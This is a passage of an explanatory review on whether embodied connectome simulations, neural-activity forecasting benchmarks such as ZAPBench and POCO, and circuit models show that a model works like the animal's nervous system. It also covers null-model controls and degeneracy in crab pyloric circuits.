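Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating combustion in the engine. The comparison is fair if the aim is to predict where the fly goes. But a component separate from the brain model produces the leg movements, so lifelike leg movements are not evidence that the brain model is right. Eon's post reports no joint angles, gait measurements or transition tables to check against those of real flies, so the evidence for a behavioural match is the video.

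### The "upload" claim

Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." He also called the result "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

Eon is far more modest in its technical post, acknowledging that the simulated fly has few senses and a handful of behaviours. In the brain model, activity in neurons that detect approaching objects reaches escape neurons, but Eon has not yet connected escape to the body. Hunger, arousal, hormones and learning are largely missing, although they change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus. Real flies have more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups, and Eon reads only a few. The team also chose by hand how strongly a stimulus should drive the sensory neurons and how sharply the body should turn when a steering neuron fires. Eon adds that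 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours, and that the results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover the fly's full range of behaviour.

In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, who led the original brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the fly is "not a full blown copy". He suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

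The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, explains in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* why the video is weak evidence even for a more modest claim. It argues that the body model and the virtual world both hide the brain model's mistakes. The walking controller turns even a noisy or badly timed command into a well-formed step. Signals from a random generator, or from another animal's brain, could also look like fly behaviour once they pass through the body model. The virtual world presents dust, a trail to follow and food one at a time, so there may be only one sensible action at each moment, and a viewer cannot tell whether the brain model is choosing between alternatives.

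Carboncopies is right that the skill of moving the legs lies outside the brain model, whether the movements are hard-coded, as it says, or come from controllers trained by imitation, as Eon says. Carboncopies is only partly right about random signals. A random signal would produce well-formed steps, but the simulated fly would also groom when it was clean and try to feed on bare sand. The brain model does contain the pathways needed to act at the right time, one from dust to grooming and another from sugar to feeding.

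However, Shiu and colleagues had already shown that without a body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes a very short program that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forwards, and concludes that the program would produce much the same video. Eon could test what the connectome contributes by shuffling the brain model's connections and counting how often the fly still groomed when dusty, but its post reports no such experiment.

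Andregg later told *The Verge* that uploading has different levels. But as *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes, this defence would make any model that uses anatomical wiring a partial upload, including Shiu and colleagues' model before Eon gave it a body.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Within weeks of Eon's video, a University of Washington group posted a deliberately absurd counterexample. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk.

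The worm part contained all 302 neurons of an adult *C. elegans*. Each connection's strength was based on its number of synapses, and its sign on the neurotransmitter. The neurons' activity varied smoothly instead of spiking, as it does in most real worm neurons. Brunton and colleagues did not train any of these values.

In the fly's body, 148 sensors measured the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles were changing. The researchers sent random mixtures of these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They ignored what each neuron detects in a living worm, so a neuron that normally senses chemicals might receive information about a fly's knee.

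At the other end, an artificial neural network called the motor decoder compressed the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and converted these into forces for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs. The researchers trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusted it through trial and error to increase its reward. The reward was higher the more closely the simulated legs followed the joint angles recorded from real walking flies.

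The simulated animal, which combined a worm's nervous system with a fly's body, walked realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination like those of real flies. The worm's neurons were active in rhythm with the steps. Brunton and colleagues attribute this to the leg sensors driving the neurons, and they call the model "scientifically meaningless". Worms have no legs, and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons of any kind.

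The worm's wiring did not need to be right for the legs because the decoder did all the learning. Brunton and colleagues compare the arrangement to reservoir computing, in which a fixed network turns its input into many signals, each a different mix of recent inputs, and a trained readout combines them into the output the task requires. The network has to produce signals varied enough for the readout to use, but its exact connections matter little. Brunton and colleagues therefore state that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

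Eon's team set the links between its fly's brain and body by hand, whereas in the sphinx a network learned the link to the legs. The two simulations therefore differ in more than their brains. In both, the ability to walk comes from trained parts outside the connectome.

### The missing control

Brunton and colleagues never ran the random network. In the reviews *eLife* published with *The digital sphinx*, one of the three reviewers objected to this and asked the researchers to replace the worm connectome in turn with a random network, a shuffled version of the connectome and some other simple dynamical system.

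Random networks might walk worse than the worm connectome. Another reviewer pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, so their wiring may contain circuits that are good at producing rhythms, which walking also needs. If random networks did walk worse, the worm's wiring would be contributing to the walking, and "meaningless" would be too strong. The third reviewer made a similar point and suspected that a worm connectome would struggle with less rhythmic behaviours, such as navigating by sight.

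Another possibility is that the worm's network contributes almost nothing. Its input signals describe the positions of the fly's legs, and the decoder might just recover those positions from the worm's motor neurons. Connecting the sensors directly to the decoder, bypassing the worm's network, would test this.

Even without these controls, a single counterexample is enough to show that realistic walking can come from the wrong nervous system, and the *eLife* editors judged the evidence for this to be solid. The controls would show why this happens and how far the problem extends. One reviewer thought it extends beyond reinforcement learning to any large model trained to reproduce behaviour, and added that copying a short stretch of movement may not be demanding.

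Even if a model uses a fly connectome and sensible sensory wiring, measurements of ordinary walking can't show whether its simulated nervous system works like the real one if its decoder was trained to reproduce ordinary walking. A better test would use a situation that was absent from the training. For example, researchers have studied real flies on treadmills whose left and right belts can move at different speeds. On such a treadmill, a model trained only on ordinary walking would have to adjust its steps without an example to copy.

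### Does the biological wiring make a difference?

A null model deliberately leaves out biological detail to test whether that detail matters. For a connectome, it is usually a network with the same number of neurons and connections but different wiring. If the null model scores as well as the connectome, the score is not evidence that the wiring is right.

The choice of null model can decide the result. The crudest option is to connect neurons entirely at random. This also removes the large differences between neurons, some of which have thousands of connections and others only a few, so the random network may do badly for reasons unrelated to who connects to whom. A stricter option is degree-preserving rewiring. The researcher repeatedly picks two connections and swaps their targets:

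$$(a \to b),\ (c \to d) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad (a \to d),\ (c \to b)$$

Every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, but its partners change.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, shows how much this choice can matter. The experiment had no body. It used the network of Lappalainen and colleagues, with about 1.5 million connections, and trained it to report the direction of a moving edge. Dhiman compared the connectome with a series of increasingly fair controls, measuring the error on the task and the average activity of the neurons. The table gives the control's value minus the connectome's after five training steps, so positive numbers favour the connectome:

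| Starting parameters | Control network | Difference in error | Difference in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously trained on the connectome | Fully random | +0.184 | +1.206 |
| Untrained | Fully random | −0.002 | +0.032 |
| Untrained | Degree-preserving | +0.0003 | −0.011 |

The connectome appeared to learn better and need less activity than a rewired network, largely because both networks started with parameters already adapted to the connectome. When both started from scratch, the difference in error disappeared, as did most of the difference in activity. The rest disappeared when the rewiring preserved each neuron's number of connections. A further check with five independently rewired networks gave similar results.

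Dhiman's experiment is good evidence that an unfair control can create a false advantage, but much weaker evidence that the fly's wiring makes no difference. The networks trained for only 5 or 10 steps and may not have learned the task at all. The correct answer was a direction expressed as two coordinates, and a network that always answered zero for both would have an average squared error of 0.5 per coordinate. After five steps, the connectome's error was about 0.516 and the rewired networks' error was about 0.517. If the program averaged over the two coordinates, as such programs usually do, neither was yet doing better than a network that always answered zero.

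Each rewired network also kept at least two thirds of the fly's 1.5 million connections, because Dhiman made 250,000 swaps and each swap changes two connections. If swaps pick connections at random, changing 99 percent of them would take about 3.5 million swaps. Dhiman acknowledges the short training and the incomplete rewiring, and limits the conclusion to early learning on this one task.

In a larger experiment, the wiring did help. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues used the fly's brain connectome as a controller, called FlyGM, for a simulated fly body. They fixed the connections and their strengths and trained everything else: the network that delivers sensory signals, the rule by which neurons update their activity, and the decoder that moves the body. They first trained FlyGM to imitate an existing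 artificial controller, which had learned from real fly movements, and then improved it with reinforcement learning.

Jin and colleagues gave several other networks the same training and measured how many degrees the fly's orientation was off target. The fast turn in this table is slightly more than one full rotation a second:

| Controller | Error walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error in a fast turn at 3 cm/s |
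|---|---|---|
| Connectome with synaptic strengths | 4.96° | 8.29° |
| Connectome with all strengths equal | 4.91° | 11.00° |
| Degree-preserving rewiring, strengths equal | 7.84° | 13.55° |
| Fully random network, strengths equal | 12.11° | 125.36° |
| Conventional neural network | 6.76° | 13.90° |

The paper's main comparison for the fast turn is between the connectome, at 8.29 degrees, and a rewired network, at 13.55 degrees. These networks differ in synaptic strengths as well as wiring, because only the connectome had realistic strengths. When the two networks have equal strengths, the connectome's figure rises to 11.00 degrees, so the wiring accounts for only about half of the gap. In straight walking, the strengths made no difference, and the wiring accounts for the whole gap.

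This is a real advantage for the fly's wiring, but it could come from the brain's fairly coarse organisation. A fly's brain has separate groups of neurons for sensing, processing and producing movement, with typical numbers of connections between the groups. Degree-preserving rewiring scrambles this organisation. A stricter null model would keep the number of connections between each pair of cell types and shuffle only which individual neurons connect. If that network controlled the body just as well, the exact neuron-to-neuron wiring would not matter for this task. Jin and colleagues did not report this test.

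A wiring diagram can make a controller easier to train without making it work like a fly. Each neuron in FlyGM has a state of 32 numbers, which has no direct biological counterpart. FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory, while Shiu and colleagues treat it as inhibitory, so at least one of the two models is wrong about whether many neurons excite or inhibit others. FlyGM can still walk, turn and fly, so good movement does not seem to guarantee that a model has these basic facts right.

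### Flies that play video games

The problem became more visible after Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced, on 3 September 2026, a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia research campus and other partners. Within days, programmers were using the map to play video games. In a version of the shooting game Doom, each frame stimulates sensory neurons, the network's activity operates the controls, and damage to the player activates two dopamine neurons as a learning signal. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes this project and another in which the fly network plays Super Mario 64, jumping and repeatedly bumping into walls. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* also lists the rhythm game Beat Saber and the building game Minecraft.

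In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the source code behind the demonstrations and found that most did not include a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber developer said that the system had overtrained on one piece of music and failed on others, so it was hardly using its visual input. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own parameters. In those cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". No real fly has played Doom, so there is also no animal behavior to compare with these demonstrations.

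The new map could still improve embodied models. It includes the nerve cord, so modellers can try to replace pre-trained walking controllers with the circuits that move a fly's legs. Mineault considers a working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

### What a behavioural match can establish

A behavioural match is more informative when the modellers specify the circuit in advance and then test it on something new. *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors* (Liu, Loring and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. It models the optomotor response in larval zebrafish, in which a fish uses the movement of its visual surroundings to steer and swim against a current.

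The simulated fish simZFish has a 4-millimetre body, two cameras for eyes and a tail with six motors. Its neural circuit is based on earlier brain recordings and behavioural experiments. Signals pass from a model retina to the pretectum, a brain region that combines motion seen by the two eyes, and then to neurons that control how often the fish swims and which way it turns.

The simulated fish closely reproduced the response of real larvae. Some of this agreement was expected, because the circuit came from experiments on the same behaviour, but adding the body also showed which part of the view the circuit needs. When the researchers fed motion from the whole retina into the circuit, the response failed. The eyes face sideways, so a current produces conflicting motion in different parts of the view, and the signals cancelled out. The response returned when the circuit received input only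 from the lower rear part of the view. That region also drives the response most strongly in real fish, and the simulation may explain why.

The most useful result was a wrong prediction, described in Robohub's *Simulated zebrafish and a vision-equipped robotic fish* (2026), an account by members of the team. When the researchers showed the two eyes motion in opposite directions, a stimulus new to the model, the simulated fish turned strongly but real fish barely turned. The mismatch led the team to return to the microscope and record tens of thousands of neurons in living fish. They found that what the model treated as one class of pretectal neurons was several subtypes. Some preferred forward motion and others backward motion, and their response to one eye was suppressed when the other eye saw forward motion.

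Adding the subtypes to the circuit made the simulated fish behave much more like real ones, including when its two eyes saw motion in opposite directions. That stimulus is no longer an independent test, because the researchers revised the model after seeing how real fish responded to it. The evidence for the revision comes mainly from the recordings, which confirmed that the predicted types of neurons exist.

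A mismatch like this one shows that something in the model is wrong, but not whether the fault lies in the circuit, the body or the simulated surroundings. A match supports the narrower conclusion that the model's mechanism is sufficient to produce the behaviour under the test conditions. Sufficiency can be hard to test in a real animal. Auke Ijspeert, one of the project's leaders, explains in Wevolver's *Roboticists reverse engineer zebrafish navigation* that experimenters can remove a mechanism to see whether it is necessary, but cannot remove all the others to see whether it is sufficient.

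The researchers put simZFish in a virtual river where it could detect the current only by sight, and it turned and swam upstream whichever way it faced at the start. They then ran the same circuit on an 80-centimetre robot in a real river near Lausanne. The robot stayed in view of an overhead drone for 58 seconds with its vision on, but for about 37 seconds when it swam blind and 20 seconds when it drifted.

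The robot is weaker evidence about the larva than the simulation is. It is 200 times longer than the larva, so water flows around it differently, and the team discarded about half of the river trials because of collisions or lost signals. The simulated fish could hold its position only in a gentle current. Together, the robot and the simulation show that vision can be enough for a fish to hold its place in moving water. Real larvae also detect flow with the lateral line, a row of sensors along the body, and the simulation cannot show how much they rely on each sense.

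## What does predicting recorded brain activity show?

An embodied model can walk or swim convincingly even if its simulated nervous system does not match the animal's, so researchers also compare models directly with the animal's neurons. In one such comparison, a forecasting test, they give the model part of a recording of the animal's brain activity and score how well it predicts what the neurons did next. The score is objective but hard to interpret, because a model can predict neural activity well for reasons that have little to do with how the brain produces it.

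### Context, horizon and baseline

A forecasting model receives the activity of *N* neurons over a stretch of time called the context. It predicts each neuron's activity at every step up to a limit called the horizon. A common score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted activity *â* and the recorded activity *a*:

$$\text{MAE}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|\,N}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\hat{a}_n(t+h) - a_n(t+h)\right|$$

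Here *h* is the number of steps ahead, and *T* is the set of moments from which the model makes a forecast. Whether a given error is good or poor depends on how much the activity varies, so researchers compare it with the error of a baseline, a simple rule that uses no knowledge of the brain.

Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *POCO*, forecast calcium recordings from zebrafish, mice and worms. Their baseline repeats the last recorded value. This is hard to beat over short periods, because calcium signals change slowly and each image looks much like the one before. Suppose a neuron's activity has a variance of 1 and correlates at 0.9 with its own activity one step later, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. The mean squared error of copying the last value is then:

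$$2\,(1 - 0.9^h)$$

Copying has an error of 0.2 one step ahead, so it accounts for 80 percent of the variance. Ten steps ahead, its error is 1.3, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting the neuron's average.

Duan and colleagues score a model by how far it reduces the squared error of copying, averaged over 16 steps. A score of 0 is no better than copying, and 1 is perfect. In the example above, a rule that moves the last value towards the average by the right amount at each step would score 0.31, although it ignores every other neuron. The real scores should be read with that in mind. This table compares a small network that uses only each signal's own past with POCO, which adds information from the whole recorded population. Both trained on several animals' recordings:

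| Recording | Own past only | With the population (POCO) |
|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish, first laboratory, 512 summary signals | 0.417 | 0.525 |
| Zebrafish, second laboratory, 512 summary signals | 0.370 | 0.440 |
| Zebrafish, first laboratory, single neurons | 0.254 | 0.251 |
| Zebrafish, second laboratory, single neurons | 0.417 | 0.429 |
| Mouse | 0.409 | 0.420 |
| Worm, first laboratory | 0.348 | 0.364 |
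| Worm, second laboratory | 0.274 | 0.213 |

Giving a model information about other neurons clearly improves its predictions when the fish recordings are condensed into summary signals. It makes little difference for single neurons, and it makes one set of worm forecasts worse. Real neurons respond to input from other neurons, so a model that gains almost nothing from this information has probably learned how calcium signals rise and fade rather than how the circuit works.

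### One step ahead or many

Researchers train many models only to predict the next step, always giving them the true recording as input during training. This is called teacher forcing. To run such a model as a simulation, researchers have to feed its own predictions back into it, and small errors then build up. Suppose a real burst of activity shrinks by 5 percent a step, while the model makes it grow by 2 percent. After one step, the model is wrong by only 7 percent of the burst's original size. After 32 steps, the real burst has shrunk to 19 percent of its original size, while the model predicts 188 percent.

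Duan and colleagues included a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that builds its forecast one step at a time. Trained on one recording at a time, it did worse than copying the last recorded value in four of the five datasets. Free running, in which a model runs on its own predictions, can work better than this. The model in *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) was trained with teacher forcing, which supplies the recorded activity at each step, and its activity neither died out nor exploded when it ran freely. However, its reported error of less than 0.02 is for the next step only.

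In *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System* (2024), Simeon and colleagues trained networks to predict the next step of worm brain activity. The error fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further improvement required multiplying the data. The networks could not produce good long forecasts, and Simeon and colleagues concluded that recording more activity was a promising way to improve the networks.

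### What the test holds out

The easiest test is to predict a later part of the same recording the model was trained on. If a fish sees the same moving stripes every minute, a model can do well by reproducing the fish's average response to them. Testing on a type of stimulus that was left out of training removes that shortcut. Testing on an animal that was left out is harder still, because a given neuron in one fish or mouse has no exact counterpart in another. Models that work across animals usually have a shared part and a part fitted to each individual, so even a "new" animal has to supply some training data, and a fair report includes the amount.

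POCO's scores rose in all five datasets when it trained on several recordings together, so animals share something that a model can learn. But POCO was tested on held-out parts of the same recordings it trained on, so its scores do not measure how well it would predict activity in a new animal.

The prediction task can also differ. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for transfer between animals, scores forecasting separately from co-smoothing, in which a model estimates the activity of some neurons from that of others recorded at the same time. A model can succeed at co-smoothing without predicting future activity.

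### ZAPBench

The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, or *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), is the most complete forecasting test so far. It uses a two-hour recording of brain activity in one six-day-old zebrafish. The researchers paralysed the fish, held it in place under a microscope and projected moving patterns beneath it. Electrodes on its tail picked up the commands to swim, and in some conditions the patterns moved in response, as if the fish were swimming.

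The microscope imaged the brain every 0.914 seconds, 7,879 times in all, and software identified 71,721 neurons. There were nine conditions:

| Condition | What the fish saw |
|---|---|
| Gain | Forward-moving stripes that responded strongly or weakly to swimming |
| Dots | Flickering dots that sometimes moved together |
| Flash | Light and dark, alternating every 30 seconds |
| Taxis | Light or dark on each side separately |
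| Turning | Stripes moving in four directions |
| Position | A brief forward push, a pause, then moving stripes |
| Open loop | Forward-moving stripes that ignored the fish's swimming |
| Rotation | Rotating stripes |
| Dark | Nothing |

Lueckmann and colleagues held out the taxis condition from training and divided each of the other conditions into 70 percent for training, 10 percent for choosing between models and 20 percent for testing. A model receives either 4 steps of context (under 4 seconds) or 256 steps (about 4 minutes) and predicts the next 32 steps (about half a minute).

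The benchmark has two baselines. One predicts the average of each neuron's recent activity. The other predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus. Most models beat the first, but the second was harder to beat. With the short context, models predicting 32 steps (about half a minute) ahead beat it in only 53 of 120 runs, so this baseline was often as good as a trained network. Models given the long context did better.

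With the long context, a model that treated every neuron separately performed about as well as models that could combine information across neurons. With the short context, a video model that directly predicted the microscope's three-dimensional images performed best. Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* that its one-step error was about 8 percent lower than the error of the best model using extracted neuron signals. On the held-out taxis condition, the advantage was about 6 percent at one step and disappeared for predictions further ahead.

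Immer and colleagues also tested where the advantage came from. They replaced the image of each neuron with a uniform patch of the neuron's average brightness, and the error stayed at 0.0267. When they shuffled which signal belonged to which location, the error rose to 0.0272. The model was therefore using relationships between neurons in different places, but these reduced its error by only about 2 percent.

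Pre-training on two or eight additional fish raised the error slightly, from 0.0257 to 0.0259, whereas 14 percent more data from the same fish lowered it to 0.0253. Immer and colleagues suspect that the additional fish did not help because signal and noise differ between recordings. POCO did benefit from training on several animals, perhaps because it learns separate settings for each recording and each neuron.

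### AI-written forecasters

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, soon improved on these ZAPBench results with a Google system that writes and tests its own code. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and a search algorithm chooses which versions to develop further. With the short context, the system's best program beat every earlier model except at one step ahead, where the video model was still better. A second search, aimed only at one-step forecasts, produced a program that beat the video model there too.

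Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, applied another AI system to one-step forecasting and gives the errors as numbers:

| Model | One-step error | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Video model | 0.0182 | 36 hours on 16 high-end processors |
| Google's AI-written program | 0.0176 | Under 2 hours on one older, slower processor |
| Aster's AI-written program | 0.0182 | Up to 3 hours on one older, slower processor |

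The AI-written programs needed much less computation to forecast brain activity, but the best of them reduced the error by only about 3 percent. The fish saw each stimulus too few times for researchers to estimate a noise ceiling, so nobody knows how much further the error could fall.

Errors this low can also occur when predictions are poor, because many neurons are quiet most of the time. Activity in the dataset can range from −0.25 to 1.5, so an error of 0.018 is about 1 percent of the range. But if a neuron had an activity of 0.5 for 2 percent of the recording and zero for the rest, a model that always predicted zero would miss every burst and still have an error of only 0.01. No other constant prediction would have a lower mean absolute error, because the median minimises that error and this neuron's median activity is zero. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that the score is of little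 use for judging whether predicted activity is realistic, and they suggest adding measures of its rhythms and its spread of possible outcomes.

Like correlation, mean absolute error can favour a model that predicts a typical outcome over an exact copy of the fish, because the copy adds randomness of its own. The leading forecasters are not simulations in the usual sense, because they don't calculate each step from the one before. The video model calculates the image 20 steps ahead without calculating the 19 in between, which Immer and colleagues found worked better than going frame by frame. Google's general-purpose program produces all its steps at once.

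Aygün and colleagues also asked their system for a more biological program, built from equations for the ion channels in each neuron. It predicted activity as well as some of the simpler models did, but not as well as the video model. The program had no synapses, and it kept readjusting each neuron's properties according to that neuron's recent activity. A flexible forecasting program can therefore contain realistic neuron equations without being a model of the circuit.

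### Predicting responses in the mouse

Another kind of test asks the model to predict activity from the stimulus instead of from past activity. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (*Nature*, 2025), Wang and colleagues recorded neurons in the visual cortex of several mice watching natural videos. They trained a network to predict each neuron's response from the video and from the mouse's behaviour, such as running. The trained network is often called a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex.

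The network has a core shared between mice and a smaller part fitted to each animal's neurons, so Wang and colleagues could adapt it to a new mouse with relatively little data. The network also predicted responses to stimuli unlike its training videos, including moving dots and noise patterns. This is better evidence than a low one-step forecasting error, because the network could not have succeeded by copying recent activity or memorising responses to these stimuli.

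However, a model of this kind predicts only the activity that the video and the measured behaviour can explain, and leaves out whatever the cortex generates for other reasons. The network also does not contain the mouse's wiring or simulate it to make predictions. Wang and colleagues did find that what the network had learned about each neuron helped predict that neuron's anatomical type and connections, which suggests that function and wiring are related.

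### Stimuli designed by the model

A model that predicts responses can also propose a new experiment. Walker, Sinz and colleagues did this in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They recorded thousands of neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex and trained a network to predict their responses to images. For a chosen neuron *n*, they then searched for the image *x* that would produce the largest predicted response *f*:

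$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_n(x), \quad \text{with contrast limited}$$

An algorithm finds such an image by repeatedly making small changes to its pixels that raise the prediction. The researchers then showed the finished images to the same mice, and the chosen neurons responded more strongly to them than to control images. Many of the finished images had complex features, unlike the simple striped patches that textbooks describe as ideal for this area.

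This test is demanding because the search exploits the model's mistakes. If the network wrongly predicts a huge response to some odd pattern, the algorithm is likely to find that pattern, and the real neuron will fail to respond. A network with many such errors would do badly even if it predicted responses to ordinary images well. But the test only compares responses to images, so two circuits that produce the same responses in different ways would both pass.

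### A network trained only on movement

A network can also be compared with neural recordings even if it was never trained to predict neurons. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues built a simulated rat body controlled by an artificial network. They used reinforcement learning to train the network to imitate the movements of real, freely moving rats. They had also recorded neurons in those rats' motor cortex and striatum, two regions involved in controlling movement.

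The network's internal activity was a better predictor of the recorded neurons' activity than any measured feature of the rats' movements, such as joint position. Aldarondo and colleagues took this as a sign that both regions help calculate the forces needed for an intended movement, a calculation the network also had to perform.

Predicting neural activity is stronger evidence than realistic movement alone, since the network was trained without neural data. But it supports a claim only about what the brain regions compute, not about their circuits. The network had no rat wiring, and the researchers had to fit a mapping from its units to the rats' neurons. Such a mapping can find shared information in two systems organised very differently, much as the trained decoder in the "digital sphinx" extracted useful signals from a worm's connectome.

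### An accurate forecast from the wrong circuit

Suppose light activates neuron A and, half a second later, neuron B, through separate pathways. A model can accurately predict B's activity from A's, even though the neurons aren't connected. Its predictions will keep working while light drives both neurons but will fail as soon as something affects only one.

Nobody knows the full circuit of a real brain, so it is hard to check whether a model that predicts its activity well has made this kind of mistake. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, therefore replaced the animal with simZFish, the simulated zebrafish whose circuit is known exactly. They recorded 36 of its neural units while showing its two eyes four combinations of motion. They used three combinations for training and ordinary testing and held out the fourth.

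The first test used the true circuit as a forecaster. When it received the visual input, its error was almost zero. Without that input, it did worse than a rule that predicts the recent average, because its activity died away while the recorded activity continued in a fish that was still seeing motion. A benchmark that leaves out sensory input can therefore rank the correct mechanism below a trivial baseline. Real recordings always leave out some input. The ZAPBench models can use the visual stimulus but have no record of what the fish smelled or felt.

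Next, the team used Google's code-writing system to search for models, this time including the visual input. Averaged over all horizons, the best program's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods. However, the program's accuracy dropped sharply on the held-out combination of motion.

To see why, the researchers measured how a small change in one unit *j* affected the model's next prediction for another unit *i*:

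$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial \hat{a}_i(t)}{\partial a_j(t-1)}$$

In simZFish's true circuit, late-stage units in the pretectum, a visual area, depend on input from early-stage units. The program missed most of those connections. It relied instead on nonexistent connections among the late-stage units, using their past activity as a substitute for processing what the fish saw.

The team then repeated the search, this time specifying which units connect but not how strongly, or whether each connection excites or inhibits. The best program from this search recovered the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition. Its error in the connections was more than 30 times smaller than the first program's, and it performed much better on the held-out motion.

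This result clearly shows that a low forecasting error does not identify the circuit, but it is weaker evidence that adding a connectome would solve the problem in a living fish. The second search started with the information that the late units do not connect to each other, which ruled out the first program's main mistake. The test also had only 36 units, all observed without noise, compared with 71,721 in ZAPBench. The ZAPBench fish itself may provide a better test, because researchers also imaged its brain with an electron microscope and are reconstructing its connectome.

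### When prediction is the goal

For some uses, the mechanism does not matter. Duan and colleagues want fast forecasts for devices that monitor a brain and stimulate it at the right moment. Such a device needs to predict the next few seconds in one animal or patient, under conditions much like those in its training data. The right test is therefore a later stretch of the same recording, and a model that treats neurons separately may be the best choice if it is faster. A digital twin can also help an experimenter choose which images to show a mouse, whether or not the twin's internal connections resemble the animal's.

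But anticipating how a fish will respond to an unfamiliar stimulus also requires prediction, and in the simZFish experiment the program with the more accurate circuit predicted the response better. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski therefore recommend judging models mainly on new types of stimulus or on experiments that disturb the circuit. They also suggest a different forecasting task, in which the model receives the activity of the sensory neurons and predicts the activity of the neurons downstream. This would make it harder to score well by extrapolating from each neuron's recent activity.

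## How many different models fit the same data?

Degeneracy means that models or circuits with different internal parameters can produce the same activity or behaviour. The forecasting program that matched simZFish's activity by relying on nonexistent connections is an example. A good fit therefore does not show that a model's parameters are right. A parameter is identifiable if only one value fits the available measurements, and many parameters in nervous-system models are not identifiable.

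### The crab's stomach rhythm

The classic example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In its pyloric circuit, three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order about once a second, and they keep doing so when the ganglion is in a dish. Researchers have known for decades which of these neurons connect to each other. They are less sure how strong each connection is and how many ion channels of each kind a neuron has.

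In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated the circuit with three model neurons. They made several versions of each neuron, with different amounts of each ion channel, and chose several strengths for each synapse. Then they ran every combination, more than 20 million circuits. About a fifth fired in the right order. Recordings from real lobsters showed how much cycle length and the timing of each burst vary between healthy animals. About 2 percent of the simulated circuits, some 450,000, fell within the real range on every measure. Some of these had almost identical rhythms despite very different synapse strengths and amounts of ion channels.

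Requiring realistic timing as well as the right order removed nine tenths of the candidates. The amount of degeneracy therefore depends on what counts as a match, and Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, build this into a formal definition. A model neuron is degenerate if two widely separated sets of parameters, θ and θ′, produce equivalent activity *x*:

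$$x(t;\theta) \sim x(t;\theta') \quad \text{although} \quad \|\theta - \theta'\| \gg 0$$

The symbol ~ means whatever equivalence the researcher chooses, such as a similar firing pattern or a similar number of bursts per second. A network can also be degenerate at one level but not at another. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compares trained networks by their outputs, their activity over time and their connection strengths, and reports that variation in outputs and variation in activity do not always increase or decrease together.

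Real animals vary too. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) measured the same identifiable neuron in different crabs and found that the strength of three potassium currents varied two- to fourfold between animals. Since healthy crabs also produce their rhythm with different parameters, the spread among the simulated circuits is not just a side effect of simplified modelling.

### Why an average of real animals can fail

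Modellers often take each parameter from a different experiment, or average it over several animals. Degeneracy makes this risky. Suppose a crab neuron fires correctly only if two of its conductances, which measure how easily current flows through its ion channels, multiply to 16. One crab has conductances of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. The averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so a model built from them fails even though every measurement was exact.

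Averaging the conductances of working models is safe when every point on a straight line between two working combinations also works. This would be true if, for example, the conductances only had to add up to 10. But the combinations that work in real neurons often lie on a curve, so their average may not work.

Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed that averaging the conductances of neurons that behave alike can produce a model that behaves differently from all of them. They randomly varied five conductances in a model neuron and kept the versions that fired exactly one spike per burst. A neuron built from the average conductances of that group fired three spikes per burst. The borrowed membrane values in Shiu and colleagues' fly model may likewise not match those of any real fly neuron.

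### What recordings and wiring each leave open

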